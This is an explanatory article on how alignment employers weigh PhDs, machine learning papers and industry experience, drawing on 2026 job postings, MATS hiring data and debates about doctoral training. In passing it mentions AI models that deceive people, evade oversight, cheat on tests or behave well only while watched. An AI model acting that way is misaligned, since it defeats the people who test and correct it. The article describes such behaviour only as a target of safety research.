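# How AI alignment employers weigh a PhD, machine learning publications and industry experience

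## Who hires alignment researchers, and what they can see of an applicant

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Many applicants for alignment jobs built their careers in other work. Some hold doctorates in physics or computer science, some have published machine learning papers unrelated to safety, and some have spent years making AI products faster or more capable. An employer has to guess from this record, and from several hours of interviews and tests, how well the applicant would do alignment research.

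### Employers and job titles

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, employ safety teams. The main ones are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A team inside a lab can study models that outsiders never see and can change how the company trains its next model. Google DeepMind has an AGI Safety and Alignment Team, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. In 2026 it told applicants to the team that its models and computing power allow research that would be hard to do outside a frontier lab.

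MATS, a months-long mentored research fellowship from which safety employers often hire, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that labs separate research roles, which test new ideas, from implementation roles, which build those ideas into production models without damaging the models' other abilities. Labs rely heavily on their existing engineers for implementation, so outsiders have a better chance at research roles.

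Nonprofit research organisations are usually much smaller. In early 2024 yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews for MATS. The resulting report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, found that most small organisations grew around one founder's ideas and wanted people to pursue them. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research measure what other companies' models can do and whether those models deceive people or evade oversight. METR is also a nonprofit, so the categories overlap.

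Governments also hire alignment researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute gets access to models before their release and reviews labs' arguments that their systems are safe. It pays less than the labs do. Its 2026 posting for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000, while OpenAI's 2026 posting for a *Researcher, Alignment Science* offers $250,000 to $445,000 plus equity.

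Alignment employers often hire research scientists, who mainly choose questions and design experiments, and research engineers, who mainly build and run those experiments. In the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* posting, which closed on 30 September 2026, scientists are responsible for the conclusions and engineers for speed, reliability and reproducibility. The institute lets staff alternate between the two roles.

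Other employers have dropped the division from their job titles and call everyone a member of technical staff. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* (2026) merged the evaluator's vacancies for scientists, engineers and leaders of research streams into one. Anthropic used a single title for all research and engineering hires in 2025, but its *Join the team making AI safe* advised engineers to apply as engineers. Its candidates fell into two groups, one strong in research experience and the other in engineering, and it had tailored its interviews to these groups. An applicant's record may therefore determine which interview questions they face even when it does not affect their job title.

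### The three records

A non-safety record is a degree, papers or jobs in machine learning that were not about AI safety. The most familiar item is the PhD, which is several years of supervised original research ending in a thesis. Employers do not always care about the subject. Anthropic, for example, includes PhDs from any field when it counts those among its technical staff.

Some applicants have published papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the peer-reviewed conferences where most prominent machine learning papers appear. Many instead have work experience, either in ordinary software engineering or in capabilities work, which is research or engineering mainly meant to make AI systems more capable (for instance, by speeding up the training of a language model).

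The same person often has a PhD, machine learning publications and industry experience. Students publish conference papers during a doctorate, and a lab then hires the graduate to improve its models. When that graduate later gets an alignment job, nobody outside the hiring team can tell which part of the record persuaded the employer, or whether it was something not on the CV.

### What a CV does not list

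Safety employers also look for research taste, which is the ability to pick promising questions, design telling experiments and drop dead ends. For example, a researcher with good taste who suspects that a model cheats on its tests will look for an experiment that would come out differently if the suspicion were wrong, and will drop the project if no such experiment exists. *Research Taste Exercises* (colah, 2021), by Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, defines taste more narrowly, as roughly skill at choosing problems. The AI Security Institute required taste of research scientists in its June 2026 posting, and MATS described it in its late-2025 study as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. A list of publications is a poor guide to taste because it does not show who chose the questions or how many bad projects the applicant dropped.

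A theory of impact is an account of how a piece of research would reduce risk if it succeeded. For example, someone building a tool to read a model's internal computations might argue that developers could use it to catch a model that behaves well only while people are watching. Having a theory of impact is different from being motivated, because a person can care a great deal about the danger and still have no good account of how their own project would lessen it. Google DeepMind looks for a kind of motivation it calls mission alignment, which includes the belief that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity. It finds this especially hard to judge from a CV alone.

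MATS has a vocabulary for kinds of researcher. An iterator advances an existing agenda by fast experiments: on a team that builds lie detectors for language models, the iterator might try thirty versions in a month and find out where each one fails. A connector creates new agendas from conceptual arguments, and on the same team might argue that the detectors rest on a mistaken idea of what lying is for a language model, then propose a different line of research. Yams and colleagues name Ethan Perez as the central example of an iterator and Paul Christiano among the connectors. (MATS also has amplifiers, who mainly manage people and projects.)

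CVs are much better at revealing iterators than connectors. Of two postdoctoral researchers who have spent the same time in academia, yams and colleagues argue that the one with substantially more papers or code contributions of equal quality is the better iterator. They found no such shortcut for connectors. The method their interviewees most widely supported was long conversation with several experts, usually over weeks.

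This mattered little to employers in 2024, since few of them wanted more connectors. By late 2025, most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experimental work. If they are right, employers will learn most from CVs about the kind of researcher whose work is easiest to automate.

### From application to offer

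Hiring usually begins with a CV and some short written answers. In 2026, Google DeepMind asked for one paragraph on why the applicant would fit and one on why they wanted to join, and it urged people who had never held a safety job to explain their change of direction. According to its 2026 *Expression of Interest* notice, the AI Security Institute may use AI tools to summarise applications and help prioritise them, but people make every decision.

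Applicants who pass this screen get a short call or interview. Apollo Research spends 30 minutes on past work, motivation and practical matters, according to its *We're hiring* page as of late 2026. Google DeepMind gives a quiz at this stage, which it designed so that heavy practice would not help much.

Many employers next set a work test, in which the applicant does a task resembling the job and the employer grades it. Apollo's takes two to two and a half hours. According to METR's *Careers* page in late 2026, applicants may face a coding screen and one or more take-home tests.

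The longer interviews come next. Google DeepMind holds about four, Apollo typically holds three of an hour each, and OpenAI's take four to six hours in all, according to its undated *Interview guide*. The AI Security Institute's process can include a research interview and a behavioural one before a final conversation with senior leaders. METR often adds a work trial of about two days, in which the applicant works with the team before the hiring decision. OpenAI may ask for references after its final interviews. Google DeepMind ends by matching a very small number of candidates to particular teams, and warns that the whole process usually takes at least a couple of months.

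### Three ways a record can count

People who disagree about whether a PhD "matters" for these jobs may have different moments of this process in mind.

An employer can make a track record a formal requirement and turn down anyone who lacks one. In its June 2026 posting, the AI Security Institute required a track record of relevant, high-quality work, which could be papers, blog posts or other public contributions. It treated earlier training in a safety fellowship only as a useful signal.

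Although no rule requires a record, one can also get an applicant past the screen by persuading whoever sorts the applications. The clearest numbers on screening come from the MATS fellowship's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned 2026 working analysis that appears to be the programme's own. MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and discarded 1,399, nearly two thirds, before mentors made any choices. Mentors considered the remaining 804 applicants, and 126 received offers.

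Most of the early cuts came from a score that a language model helped to produce from the application materials. For experimental research the formula was:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied the research component by 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matched the projects they had applied for, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant who earned 8 out of 10 on every component before this adjustment would total 8.0 with directly relevant experience, 7.4 with adjacent experience and 6.4 with distant experience. Having shown the same research ability in a distant field would therefore lower the total by a fifth at the stage where MATS makes its deepest cut.

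Last, an employer can use an applicant's record as one piece of evidence in the final decision. By then the employer also has test results and interview notes, and can ask the applicant why they chose a paper's question and which parts of the work they did themselves. The answers may make the paper count for more or less. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 gave more weight to a trusted colleague's experience of working with the applicant than to credentials, interviews or publications.

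An applicant's record may help a lot at one of these points and not at all at another. Suppose the person reading CVs keeps almost every applicant with three conference papers, and the interviewers then ignore the papers. An applicant without papers who applied cold may never get an interview, but one who reached the interviews through a colleague's recommendation is at no disadvantage. General statements of hiring philosophy do not show how much a record counts at each point. OpenAI describes its hiring as "not credential-driven", so a degree is unlikely to be a strict condition, but the description does not indicate how much a degree helps when a recruiter reviews a résumé.

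### Why the question is hard

Employers rarely publish data on whom they reject or how their hires perform, and without these data even a precise figure can mislead. About half of Anthropic's technical staff have PhDs, according to the company's *Shape how AI meets the world* page as it stood in November 2026. That figure covers technical staff across the company, most of whom may not work on alignment. It also doesn't show whether applicants with PhDs were more likely to be hired, because that depends on how many of them applied. A company might receive 1,000 applications and hire 20 people, ten of them with doctorates. If 200 of the applicants had doctorates, 5% of them were hired, compared with 1.25% of the others. If 800 had doctorates, the rates would be reversed. Even the true success rates would not separate the effect of the degree from that of the abilities that helped someone earn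 it.

Most of the evidence therefore consists of postings, interviews and stated opinions. Postings at least commit an employer to something in writing, but they cover only part of the market. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open roles at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026, but warned that organisations never advertise much of their hiring for senior roles or through personal networks.

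Surveys reveal more of employers' thinking. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reported the views of 38 people running organisations in the field, and BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* drew on a smaller set of conversations. Managers in such surveys describe what they believe they reward, which may differ from what they reward when they read CVs. BlueDot and MATS also train people for these jobs, so they have some stake in the answers.

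The material also dates quickly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of work published on the subject in roughly the three years to April 2026, reported many gaps and found that the only available sources were often outdated or unreliable. When a reader asked MATS how well its 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it had not expressly checked.

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, another unsigned analysis apparently from the programme itself, is one of the few attempts to compare applications with later performance, though it covers fellows rather than employees. Across three cohorts, with 55 to 67 fellows in each comparison, application features accounted for between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Mentors rated only applicants MATS had accepted, so nobody knows how those it rejected would have done.

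## What job postings ask for

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute and METR all advertised alignment or evaluation jobs in 2026. Their main postings differ a good deal on papers and experience, but none requires a PhD unconditionally.

Employers usually separate requirements from preferences. They introduce requirements with phrases such as "minimum qualifications", "required" and "essential", and preferences with "you may be a good fit if", "you might thrive if", "preferred" and "highly desirable". Anthropic also lists things that candidates do not need. If a posting doesn't mention a credential, that is weaker evidence that applicants can do without it than an explicit statement would be, because the writer may have taken the credential for granted.

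### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has the softest wording on credentials. As of January 2026, in its posting for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, the company looks for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, some experience contributing to empirical AI research, and some familiarity with technical safety research. It lists authorship of research papers only among the things that strong candidates "may also" have, alongside experience with Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. It lists formal certifications and education credentials among the things candidates do not need.

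Under logistics on the same page, Anthropic requires at least a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. The two lines are compatible if enough experience can replace the degree. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), dated 30 June, is slightly looser, allowing any equivalent combination of education, training and experience, but its research criteria are unchanged.

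Under this wording, someone with a physics PhD and no AI work meets the education requirement but lacks some of what the team wants. A software engineer without a degree who has helped run experiments on language models is a closer match. Anthropic also runs a fellowship that provides funding and mentorship to people with little research experience. Anthropic opened the cohort starting in July 2026 to promising technical people "regardless of previous experience", a much broader criterion than any in its job postings for alignment researchers.

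OpenAI gives the doctorate more prominence. As of November 2026, its *Researcher, Alignment* posting says someone might thrive in the job if they have, among other things, a PhD or equivalent research experience in computer science, computational science, data science, cognitive science or a similar field. OpenAI also wants strong engineering skills, particularly with large machine learning systems, and a deep understanding of the science behind alignment techniques. The posting does not mention papers.

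OpenAI uses this posting to hire both research engineers and research scientists, so the PhD line applies to engineers too. The range of fields suggests that OpenAI values research training in general at least as much as a machine learning thesis. The job includes designing new ways for people to supervise AI systems, and a cognitive scientist could plausibly be better prepared for that than someone who has spent five years on neural network architectures.

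Google DeepMind published both an informal hiring post and a formal advertisement in July 2026. In the informal post, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote that the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Shah leads, was not looking for any one type of person. Some roles depend more on engineering and don't need an experienced researcher, but researchers do have to be fairly skilled engineers. The post does not mention degrees or papers.

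The formal advertisement, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), has firmer conditions. Google DeepMind requires a bachelor's degree in computer science or a related software engineering field, or equivalent practical experience. Applicants also need three years in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research, and experience of working with research teams. Google DeepMind prefers, but does not require, safety research and experience of training large models. The American version of 14 August has the same minimums.

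The three-year condition could matter more to a new graduate than the degree does. Someone finishing a machine learning PhD has probably done three years of research in the field, but it is unclear from the wording whether Google counts that as experience.

### Three teams inside the AI Security Institute

Teams at the AI Security Institute ask for different things. Its Misuse Red Team attacks the safeguards meant to stop people from using AI to do harm. The team's job posting, which closed on 30 September 2026, lists peer-reviewed publications at top machine learning conferences or journals among the signs of a good fit. It describes a strong publication record as the typical evidence that someone can do the research scientist's job. It lists alignment experience lower down, among the extras. An applicant who has published on attacking language models would match this description well, even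 if they have never thought of themselves as a safety researcher.

The AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team studies whether tests of AI systems stay reliable as models become better at recognising them. Its job posting, which closed on 7 June 2026, required a public track record but accepted blog posts as well as papers. Research scientists also need hands-on research experience with large language models and the ability to write a convincing research proposal and find flaws in claims that a system is safe.

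The Misuse Red Team names a particular kind of publication record, but only in a list of examples of expertise, and no applicant has to match the whole list. Model Transparency requires a record of public work but is flexible about where it appeared. An excellent engineer whose work is all confidential might therefore have a better chance with the Misuse Red Team, despite its emphasis on publications.

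The AI Security Institute's Alignment Red Team, which looks for misaligned behaviour in frontier models, had the strictest condition for people from outside the field. Its posting for *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed on 31 March 2026, lists among its essential requirements a substantial research project in AI safety, security or alignment that involved serious engineering and experiments on frontier language models. First-author papers at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML are highly desirable, particularly in relevant areas. On a literal reading, one unpublished safety project could meet the project requirement, but five such papers on computer vision would not.

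None of the three postings mentions a degree. They may differ on papers partly because of seniority. The institute expected to fill the Model Transparency job at £85,000 to £95,000, near the lower end of its range, but was open to hires from junior to principal level on the other two teams. The subjects may also matter, since researchers who attack machine learning systems have long had academic conferences to publish in, while a good deal of work on whether models can detect that they are being tested first appears online.

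### METR

METR's main research posting, for a member of technical staff role created in March 2026, does not mention degrees or papers either. METR (2026) wants an experienced person who knows how frontier machine learning projects succeed and fail, and who can lead large software projects from first idea to delivery. It was hiring mainly for the group that runs its evaluations on new models, and it said this work depends much more on execution and software engineering than on research science. The omission of papers is therefore weak evidence of how METR would weigh them when hiring someone to design new research.

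As of November 2025, METR's research scientist posting, which has since been merged into another, required applicants to have played a major role in at least one machine learning research project. METR also looked for rigorous, clearly written research that dealt carefully with confounders (other factors that could explain a result) and overfitting (when a method works only on the data used to develop it). Experience at a frontier lab was a bonus. METR did not ask for a degree or specify where the research had to appear.

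In March 2026, METR required at least eight years of professional cloud infrastructure experience for the engineer who would manage its servers. Since it states strict requirements for some jobs, it probably left degrees out of its research postings on purpose. Other nonprofits may well differ, because METR pays researchers about $286,000 to $503,000 and competes with the labs for them, whereas a founder with four employees and a narrow research agenda hires in a different market.

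### The 2026 postings side by side

| Posting | Degree | Papers | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Alignment Science (January to June) | Required: bachelor's or equivalent. Not needed: formal credentials | Preferred | Preferred: significant engineering, some AI research |
| OpenAI, Alignment (November) | Preferred: PhD or equivalent research experience | No mention | Preferred: strong engineering of large machine learning systems |
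| Google DeepMind, AGI Safety and Alignment (July and August) | Required: bachelor's or equivalent | No mention | Required: three years in software or machine learning, and work with research teams |
| AI Security Institute, Alignment Red Team (closed March) | No mention | Preferred: first author, leading ML conferences | Required: one substantial safety, security or alignment project, and a year of professional Python |
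| AI Security Institute, Model Transparency (closed June) | No mention | One way to meet the required public record | Required: research or engineering with large language models |
| AI Security Institute, Misuse Red Team (closed September) | No mention | Preferred: peer-reviewed, top venues | Preferred: hands-on research with large language models |
| METR, Member of Technical Staff (March) | No mention | No mention | Wanted: a history of executing machine learning research and leading software projects |

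The firmest conditions are mostly in the experience column. No employer in the table requires papers as such, and only OpenAI names the PhD.

Some employers have also begun to ask for skill in working with AI agents, which neither a degree nor an older paper can demonstrate. The AI Security Institute requires everyone it hires for Model Transparency to be able to direct AI agents and check the quality of their work. Farquhar and Shah wrote that when they judge an applicant's engineering, they mostly care how productive the person will be with strong coding agents. If other employers follow, a candidate who learned to program through years of doctoral work will have less of an advantage over one who learned recently and uses these tools well.

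### How DeepMind's wording changed

DeepMind has made public statements about PhDs for longer than the other labs have, and it has gradually emphasised the degree less. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, an interview from his time at DeepMind, Leike said that its safety team wanted people with "a machine learning PhD or equivalent experience". But he advised aspiring research scientists to do a PhD, publishing a paper before they applied and then finding a supervisor with plenty of time for them.

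In 2022, two alignment teams at DeepMind published a joint hiring post in which they did not require engineers to have a PhD. Research scientists could also do without one if they could demonstrate comparable research skill, "though we do not expect to see such candidates in practice". The teams expected scientists to have more research experience and a stronger track record of papers than engineers. They also wanted cognitive scientists, who needed a research record in their own field but did not need machine learning experience.

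The 2022 post gives a rough test for research engineers instead of requiring a credential. The teams would probably want to interview anyone who shared their interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. The boundary between engineering and research jobs was already loose. Engineers could propose and lead projects, and one had recently been the last author of a paper, usually the senior researcher's position.

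Google DeepMind reused much of this text in its hiring post of February 2025, including the sentence about comparable research skill, but deleted the remark about not expecting such candidates. Perhaps the team had met some by then, or had realised that the remark discouraged people it wanted. The formal advertisement from the same period, *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety / AGI Safety & Alignment*, was more conventional. The company wanted extensive research experience and gave a machine learning PhD as its example. It then listed a PhD again as an advantage, along with publications at venues such as NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML.

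By July 2026, the informal post and the formal advertisement for DeepMind's AGI safety team no longer mentioned a PhD. This may exaggerate the change, because the 2025 advertisement was for research scientists, while the 2026 one has "Research Engineer" in its title, though it invites applications for both scientist and engineer jobs. DeepMind had also adopted Google's headings of minimum and preferred qualifications, and an employer writing a single minimum for a mixed group of jobs will tend to state the lowest requirement that applies to any of them.

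The work had also changed. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Shah for the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025, building safety features into Gemini, the company's main AI model, involves hundreds of interacting constraints. This has raised the demand for software engineering relative to machine learning research, although research taste still matters. A team that needs more engineers will ask for fewer doctorates, even if it values a research scientist's doctorate as much as before.

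Other safety teams at DeepMind still mention a PhD in their job postings. *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety*, as of May 2026, lists a PhD or equivalent practical experience among the qualifications the team looks for. A June posting for a senior staff scientist working on the safety of Gemini required a PhD or equivalent practical experience, six years of relevant work and at least one publication (DeepMind, 2026). Another June posting, for an engineer to build safeguards, required a bachelor's degree or equivalent and listed a PhD, equivalent experience or publications as preferred (DeepMind, 2026). Whether DeepMind asks for a doctorate therefore depends on the team and the seniority of the job.

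### How far to trust the wording

Job postings mix text from the hiring team with text from a company template, and comparing several postings from one employer helps to separate the two. Anthropic's January 2026 posting for its Alignment Finetuning team had the same line about a bachelor's degree as its posting for Alignment Science. By March, its posting for alignment researchers also included an explanation of how the company states pay for sales roles. Probably nobody on the alignment team wrote either passage, so the degree line is poor evidence of what the team wants.

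The AI Security Institute's postings are more informative in this respect. Their descriptions of benefits and security checks are almost identical, but the criteria for papers vary from team to team, which suggests that somebody chose the wording for each job. Criteria written by a team can still become outdated. Anthropic raised the advertised salary for Alignment Science from $315,000–$340,000 in January 2026 to $350,000–$500,000 in March but did not change the criteria, either because the team was content with them or because nobody had reread them.

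The phrase "or equivalent" allows people without a PhD to apply, but they have to persuade someone that their experience is equivalent to a doctorate. A recruiter with two minutes for each CV would notice a doctorate immediately, but would need an hour to properly assess four years of mostly unpublished research at a start-up, which might be just as valuable. DeepMind's remark from 2022 is direct evidence that a team can offer the exception sincerely and still expect hardly anyone to qualify for it.

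A formal requirement can also matter less than a preference. Suppose 500 people apply for a job that requires at least a bachelor's degree, and 480 of them have one. The requirement removes at most 20 applicants. But if the team prefers applicants with first-author conference papers, and 60 of the 500 have them, those 60 could fill all 30 interviews the team has time for.

Employers also have an incentive to sound welcoming. METR tells people to apply even if their background seems imperfect, because it would rather review more applications than miss someone promising. The AI Security Institute encouraged anyone unsure about the Model Transparency criteria to apply anyway. An employer can give this advice honestly and still reject nearly every applicant. In both 2022 and 2025, DeepMind said that people often overestimate what it looks for, but warned in the same sentence that it expected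 the jobs to be competitive.

### Who already works there

The backgrounds of the people an employer hired would be a better check on its posting. Anthropic comes closest to publishing these. Besides its figure for PhDs, it reported in 2026 that about half of its technical staff had no previous machine learning experience and that plenty of its staff never went to college. Anthropic's *Join the team* made a similar point about machine learning experience in July 2025 but noted that some roles call for it.

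These figures show that neither a doctorate nor a machine learning background is a company-wide requirement at Anthropic. They do not show how many people had neither when they joined, because that depends on how much the two groups overlap. If everyone with a PhD also had machine learning experience, about half of the technical staff had neither. If everyone with a PhD came from a field such as physics or biology and was new to machine learning, then everyone else had machine learning experience and almost nobody lacked both.

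Anthropic's Alignment Science team may also differ from the company as a whole. It wants some experience of empirical AI research, so it probably has fewer newcomers to machine learning than, say, the teams that run Anthropic's servers.

The other employers give only a few examples of their staff's backgrounds. In 2025 Google DeepMind mentioned that at least one person had joined its safety team after more than ten years in industry. In its 2026 posting for the Misuse Red Team, the AI Security Institute told applicants that their colleagues would include former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind and people from top universities. Recruiters choose such examples because they are attractive, and neither employer says what proportion of its staff has each background. A reader could estimate this for a particular team by looking up its members' public profiles one by one, but would still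 know nothing about the applicants it turned down.

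## What a PhD shows

Someone who says that a PhD helps people get alignment jobs may mean that it teaches research skills, that it certifies skills the holder already had, or that it gives access to jobs regardless of skill. In any of these cases, many successful researchers would have doctorates, so people often confuse the three claims.

An employer mostly wants to know how good an applicant is now. If people with doctorates are better researchers on average, the degree is useful evidence, whether the university improved them or admitted people who were already good. Which of these is true matters much more to someone deciding whether to start a PhD, because if the degree only certified their ability, they would spend years on it and learn little.

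Whether a PhD mainly reflects selection or training matters to an employer when an applicant's record is unusual. Suppose someone won a place at a top department and left after a year. If graduates are good researchers mostly because admissions committees chose well, this person is almost as promising as a graduate. If graduates are good mostly because of their training, this person missed most of it, and someone with no degree who spent four years working closely with an excellent researcher would be more promising. An employer that accepts a PhD "or equivalent" therefore needs some view of how much selection and training each contribute.

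The evidence on this is very thin. *What's the causal effect of a PhD?*, a post by a graduate student, noted the strong correlation between having a PhD and doing leading alignment research, and asked whether the degree improves research taste. The student guessed that there was about a 70% chance it does if the adviser has good taste and is available, but only a 20% chance without that condition. The post suggested randomly assigning people who could not decide whether to accept a PhD place, but conceded that this would be slow.

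Selective programmes of every kind raise the same difficulty. Axios' *Tech's new pitch for college* (2026) covered programmes that tech companies offer as an alternative to university. Zack Mabel of Georgetown University said that the people these programmes accept would probably have done fine anywhere. Deming, of Harvard, said that other employers know what a degree is, while few give credit for a company's own programme once someone leaves the company. A PhD probably has a similar advantage over years of good mentoring inside a lab.

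*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, from late 2024, argues that large organisations, such as government agencies, rely on a PhD when they cannot judge technical ability themselves. The AI Security Institute is an exception, at least in its 2026 postings for three research teams, which do not mention degrees. It also employs researchers who can judge an applicant's work directly.

### Gleave's case for the doctorate

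In 2024, Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, made the most detailed case for the training claim in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. He wrote it with Ortega and McGowan, but it mainly gives his own opinions.

The argument begins with a shortage of research leads, which Gleave considers one of the field's main bottlenecks. A research lead generates ideas, filters them and decides how to respond to the results. Many people can run an experiment someone else designed, but few can develop a new agenda worth several people's time.

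Gleave argues that people learn this skill slowly and cannot practise it in isolation. Someone who tries to be purely an "ideas person" in a technical field rarely succeeds, because they have to work on a variety of projects to find out which ideas fail. Strong engineering helps by letting them try more ideas, but they still have to learn from the results. He thinks learning the skill typically takes around five years.

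Mentors matter so much in Gleave's account because research results arrive slowly. Testing an idea can take six months, whereas an experienced researcher can often tell within a conversation how promising it is. In five years, a student who learned only from finished projects would get feedback on about ten ideas, while one who took a new idea to a mentor every week would get feedback on about 250. But a mentor's judgment is only a prediction, and a student could copy the mentor's mistakes. Gleave therefore recommends learning how a range of good researchers think, including other professors and senior students, until the student has grounds to disagree with the adviser.

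A good PhD gives students three to five years of fairly secure funding, enough for at least two risky research agendas, and a strong incentive to pursue their own ideas. Their adviser's reputation also depends partly on their success. Most jobs don't provide these conditions for as long. Students also learn to write papers and defend them to people who don't already share their assumptions.

Gleave thinks the main alternatives to a PhD are usually worse for this purpose. Independent researchers are free to choose their questions but often work alone, and he thinks most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week. Research engineers learn to execute quickly, but a manager often sets their agenda. He adds that most research leads at industry labs seem to have PhDs. This is weak evidence that a PhD trains people to lead research, because labs may have preferred people with PhDs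 when they chose their leads.

Even if every step of the argument is right, its conclusion applies only to some jobs. Gleave says that a PhD is not the best preparation for most roles in AI safety, and that someone who wants to excel at contributing to experiments should join a great team as a research engineer. He would also probably choose an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit over a PhD at a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety. He concedes that a doctorate teaches students little about which results matter for safety.

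An employer who accepts all this should give a doctorate more weight when hiring someone to set a research direction than when hiring someone to build evaluations. The employer should also ask who supervised the applicant. One commenter with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience thought that students usually spend less than 1% of their working time developing and evaluating research programmes. If that is right, most doctorates include very little of the practice Gleave values.

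### Bad methods, baselines and repeated runs

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, replied that Gleave had missed the most important objection. He wrote that many PhDs teach students bad methods and bad ways of drawing conclusions, and train them to write prose that sounds clever and hides the meaning. He added that some reward fraud and many encourage a possessive attitude to ideas. Habryka accepted that plenty of PhDs avoid these problems, but thought that a student who could not find an honest, careful adviser would get better preparation from almost any other job.

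Gleave agreed with much of this and advised applicants to read a prospective adviser's research closely and ask the adviser's students hard questions. But he rejected the conclusion because he thinks that, even under a mediocre adviser, a PhD drills into students habits such as comparing a method with a baseline, running an experiment several times with different random seeds, and reporting confidence intervals. He said these habits are often missing from work by people in AI safety who had neither done a PhD nor had close mentoring.

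Without these habits, a researcher can report a result that means nothing. Imagine a new lie detector for language models that catches 80% of lies. If a much simpler detector (the baseline) catches 79%, the new one is barely better. The random seed sets the chance elements of training, such as the model's starting values, and changing it might move the score anywhere between 70% and 85%. A confidence interval shows how much of this uncertainty remains. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Leike described the same problem in reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns by trial and error. He said that ten runs that differ only in their seeds can perform very differently.

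Habryka and Gleave could both be right, since a department can insist on confidence intervals and still reward students for making a trivial finding look important. Neither offered data on how common these good and bad habits are. Gleave also acknowledged that most people he had seen study under flawed advisers became fine researchers, though he said this may be because the universities admitted capable people.

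The dispute matters less to an employer than to a prospective student, because most of these habits are visible in an applicant's work. A hiring manager can check a thesis for baselines, repeated runs and clear writing, though fraud is much harder to detect this way.

### The experience of someone who left

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who started a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany and quit. The former student agrees with Gleave that people learn research through quick feedback but, unlike Gleave, argues that they are more likely to get it in a company or nonprofit, where they usually have more frequent contact with a manager and a team. PhD students often work alone, may see their supervisor once a week, and wait months or years to learn whether a project worked. Their supervisor may not be an expert in their area.

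The location may explain part of the disagreement. Gleave is thinking of a leading researcher with time to spare, while the former student warns about PhDs in which a professor hires someone for a project already defined in a grant. Such PhDs remove much of the freedom that is supposed to develop taste. Both agree that the quality of the mentor matters more than the type of institution.

The former student also thinks academics are too far from the frontier. They have less computing power, cannot inspect the internals of the most advanced closed models, and may spend years on a problem that no AI company has. In the comments, the former student called limited computing power a "medium-sized deal", since academics can often show that an idea works on a small model and leave a company to try it on a large one. Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and designing benchmarks are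 also feasible at a university. An employer might therefore worry more about whether a graduate knows how AI companies train their models than about whether they can do research.

Even this critic says that a PhD can build research taste, lend credibility in AI governance and help with promotion at some organisations. A PhD can also be easier to get into than a safety job. One commenter called it the easiest source of research funding for anyone who does not already have one.

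### Leike's advice in 2018 and since

The belief that alignment researchers need a machine learning PhD often comes from a 2018 interview with Leike, then a research scientist at DeepMind. He said that employers usually required a PhD for researcher jobs, but not strictly for research engineer jobs. His team wanted to hire more people but could not find enough who had the training and were excited about safety. He was describing the labour market in 2018, when few other routes existed.

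Leike said that a PhD "is not actually the thing we care about". He valued the research skills that usually came with it, and he mentioned the Google Brain Residency, a training programme at Google, as another way to get similar experience. Industry labs had also hired some students halfway through their degrees. Leike thought that people who set out early as independent researchers tended not to succeed. In his view, online courses could teach them machine learning but not how to do research.

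Jan Leike, who became head of alignment at OpenAI in 2021, said in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* in July 2023 that he was hiring many machine learning researchers and engineers for a team that aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had advised in its *AI safety researcher career review* that a machine learning PhD was usually the first step. A reader commented that this might no longer be so true, and cited a later interview with Leike as the most recent reason.

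By early 2026 Leike was co-leading Alignment Science at Anthropic. Of the three labs where he has worked on alignment, only OpenAI still mentioned a PhD in its main alignment posting that year. Leike had treated the degree as a stand-in for skill from the start, so the main change since 2018 may be that employers have more ways to identify skill without relying on the degree.

### The education of MATS fellows

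The MATS fellowship is one of these other ways. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, said around January 2026 in Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that about 15% of fellows already have a PhD and about 20% have no bachelor's degree, in many cases because they are still undergraduates. He said the median age is 27 and the oldest recent fellow was between 55 and 60.

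These figures show that a selective programme accepts many people without a doctorate. It had recently accepted about 4% or 5% of those who filled in its first form. But, like Anthropic's figure for PhDs among its staff, the programme's figures do not show whether the degree helps people get in, because Kidd did not say how many applicants had one.

They also do not show whom employers hire. Kidd said that 80% of the 446 people who had completed the programme had gone on to permanent work in AI safety, including some independent researchers living on grants, but he did not break this down by degree. If 15% of the 446, or about 67 people, had doctorates, the 80% figure would be consistent with all of them or none of them having found such work, since about 89 alumni had not.

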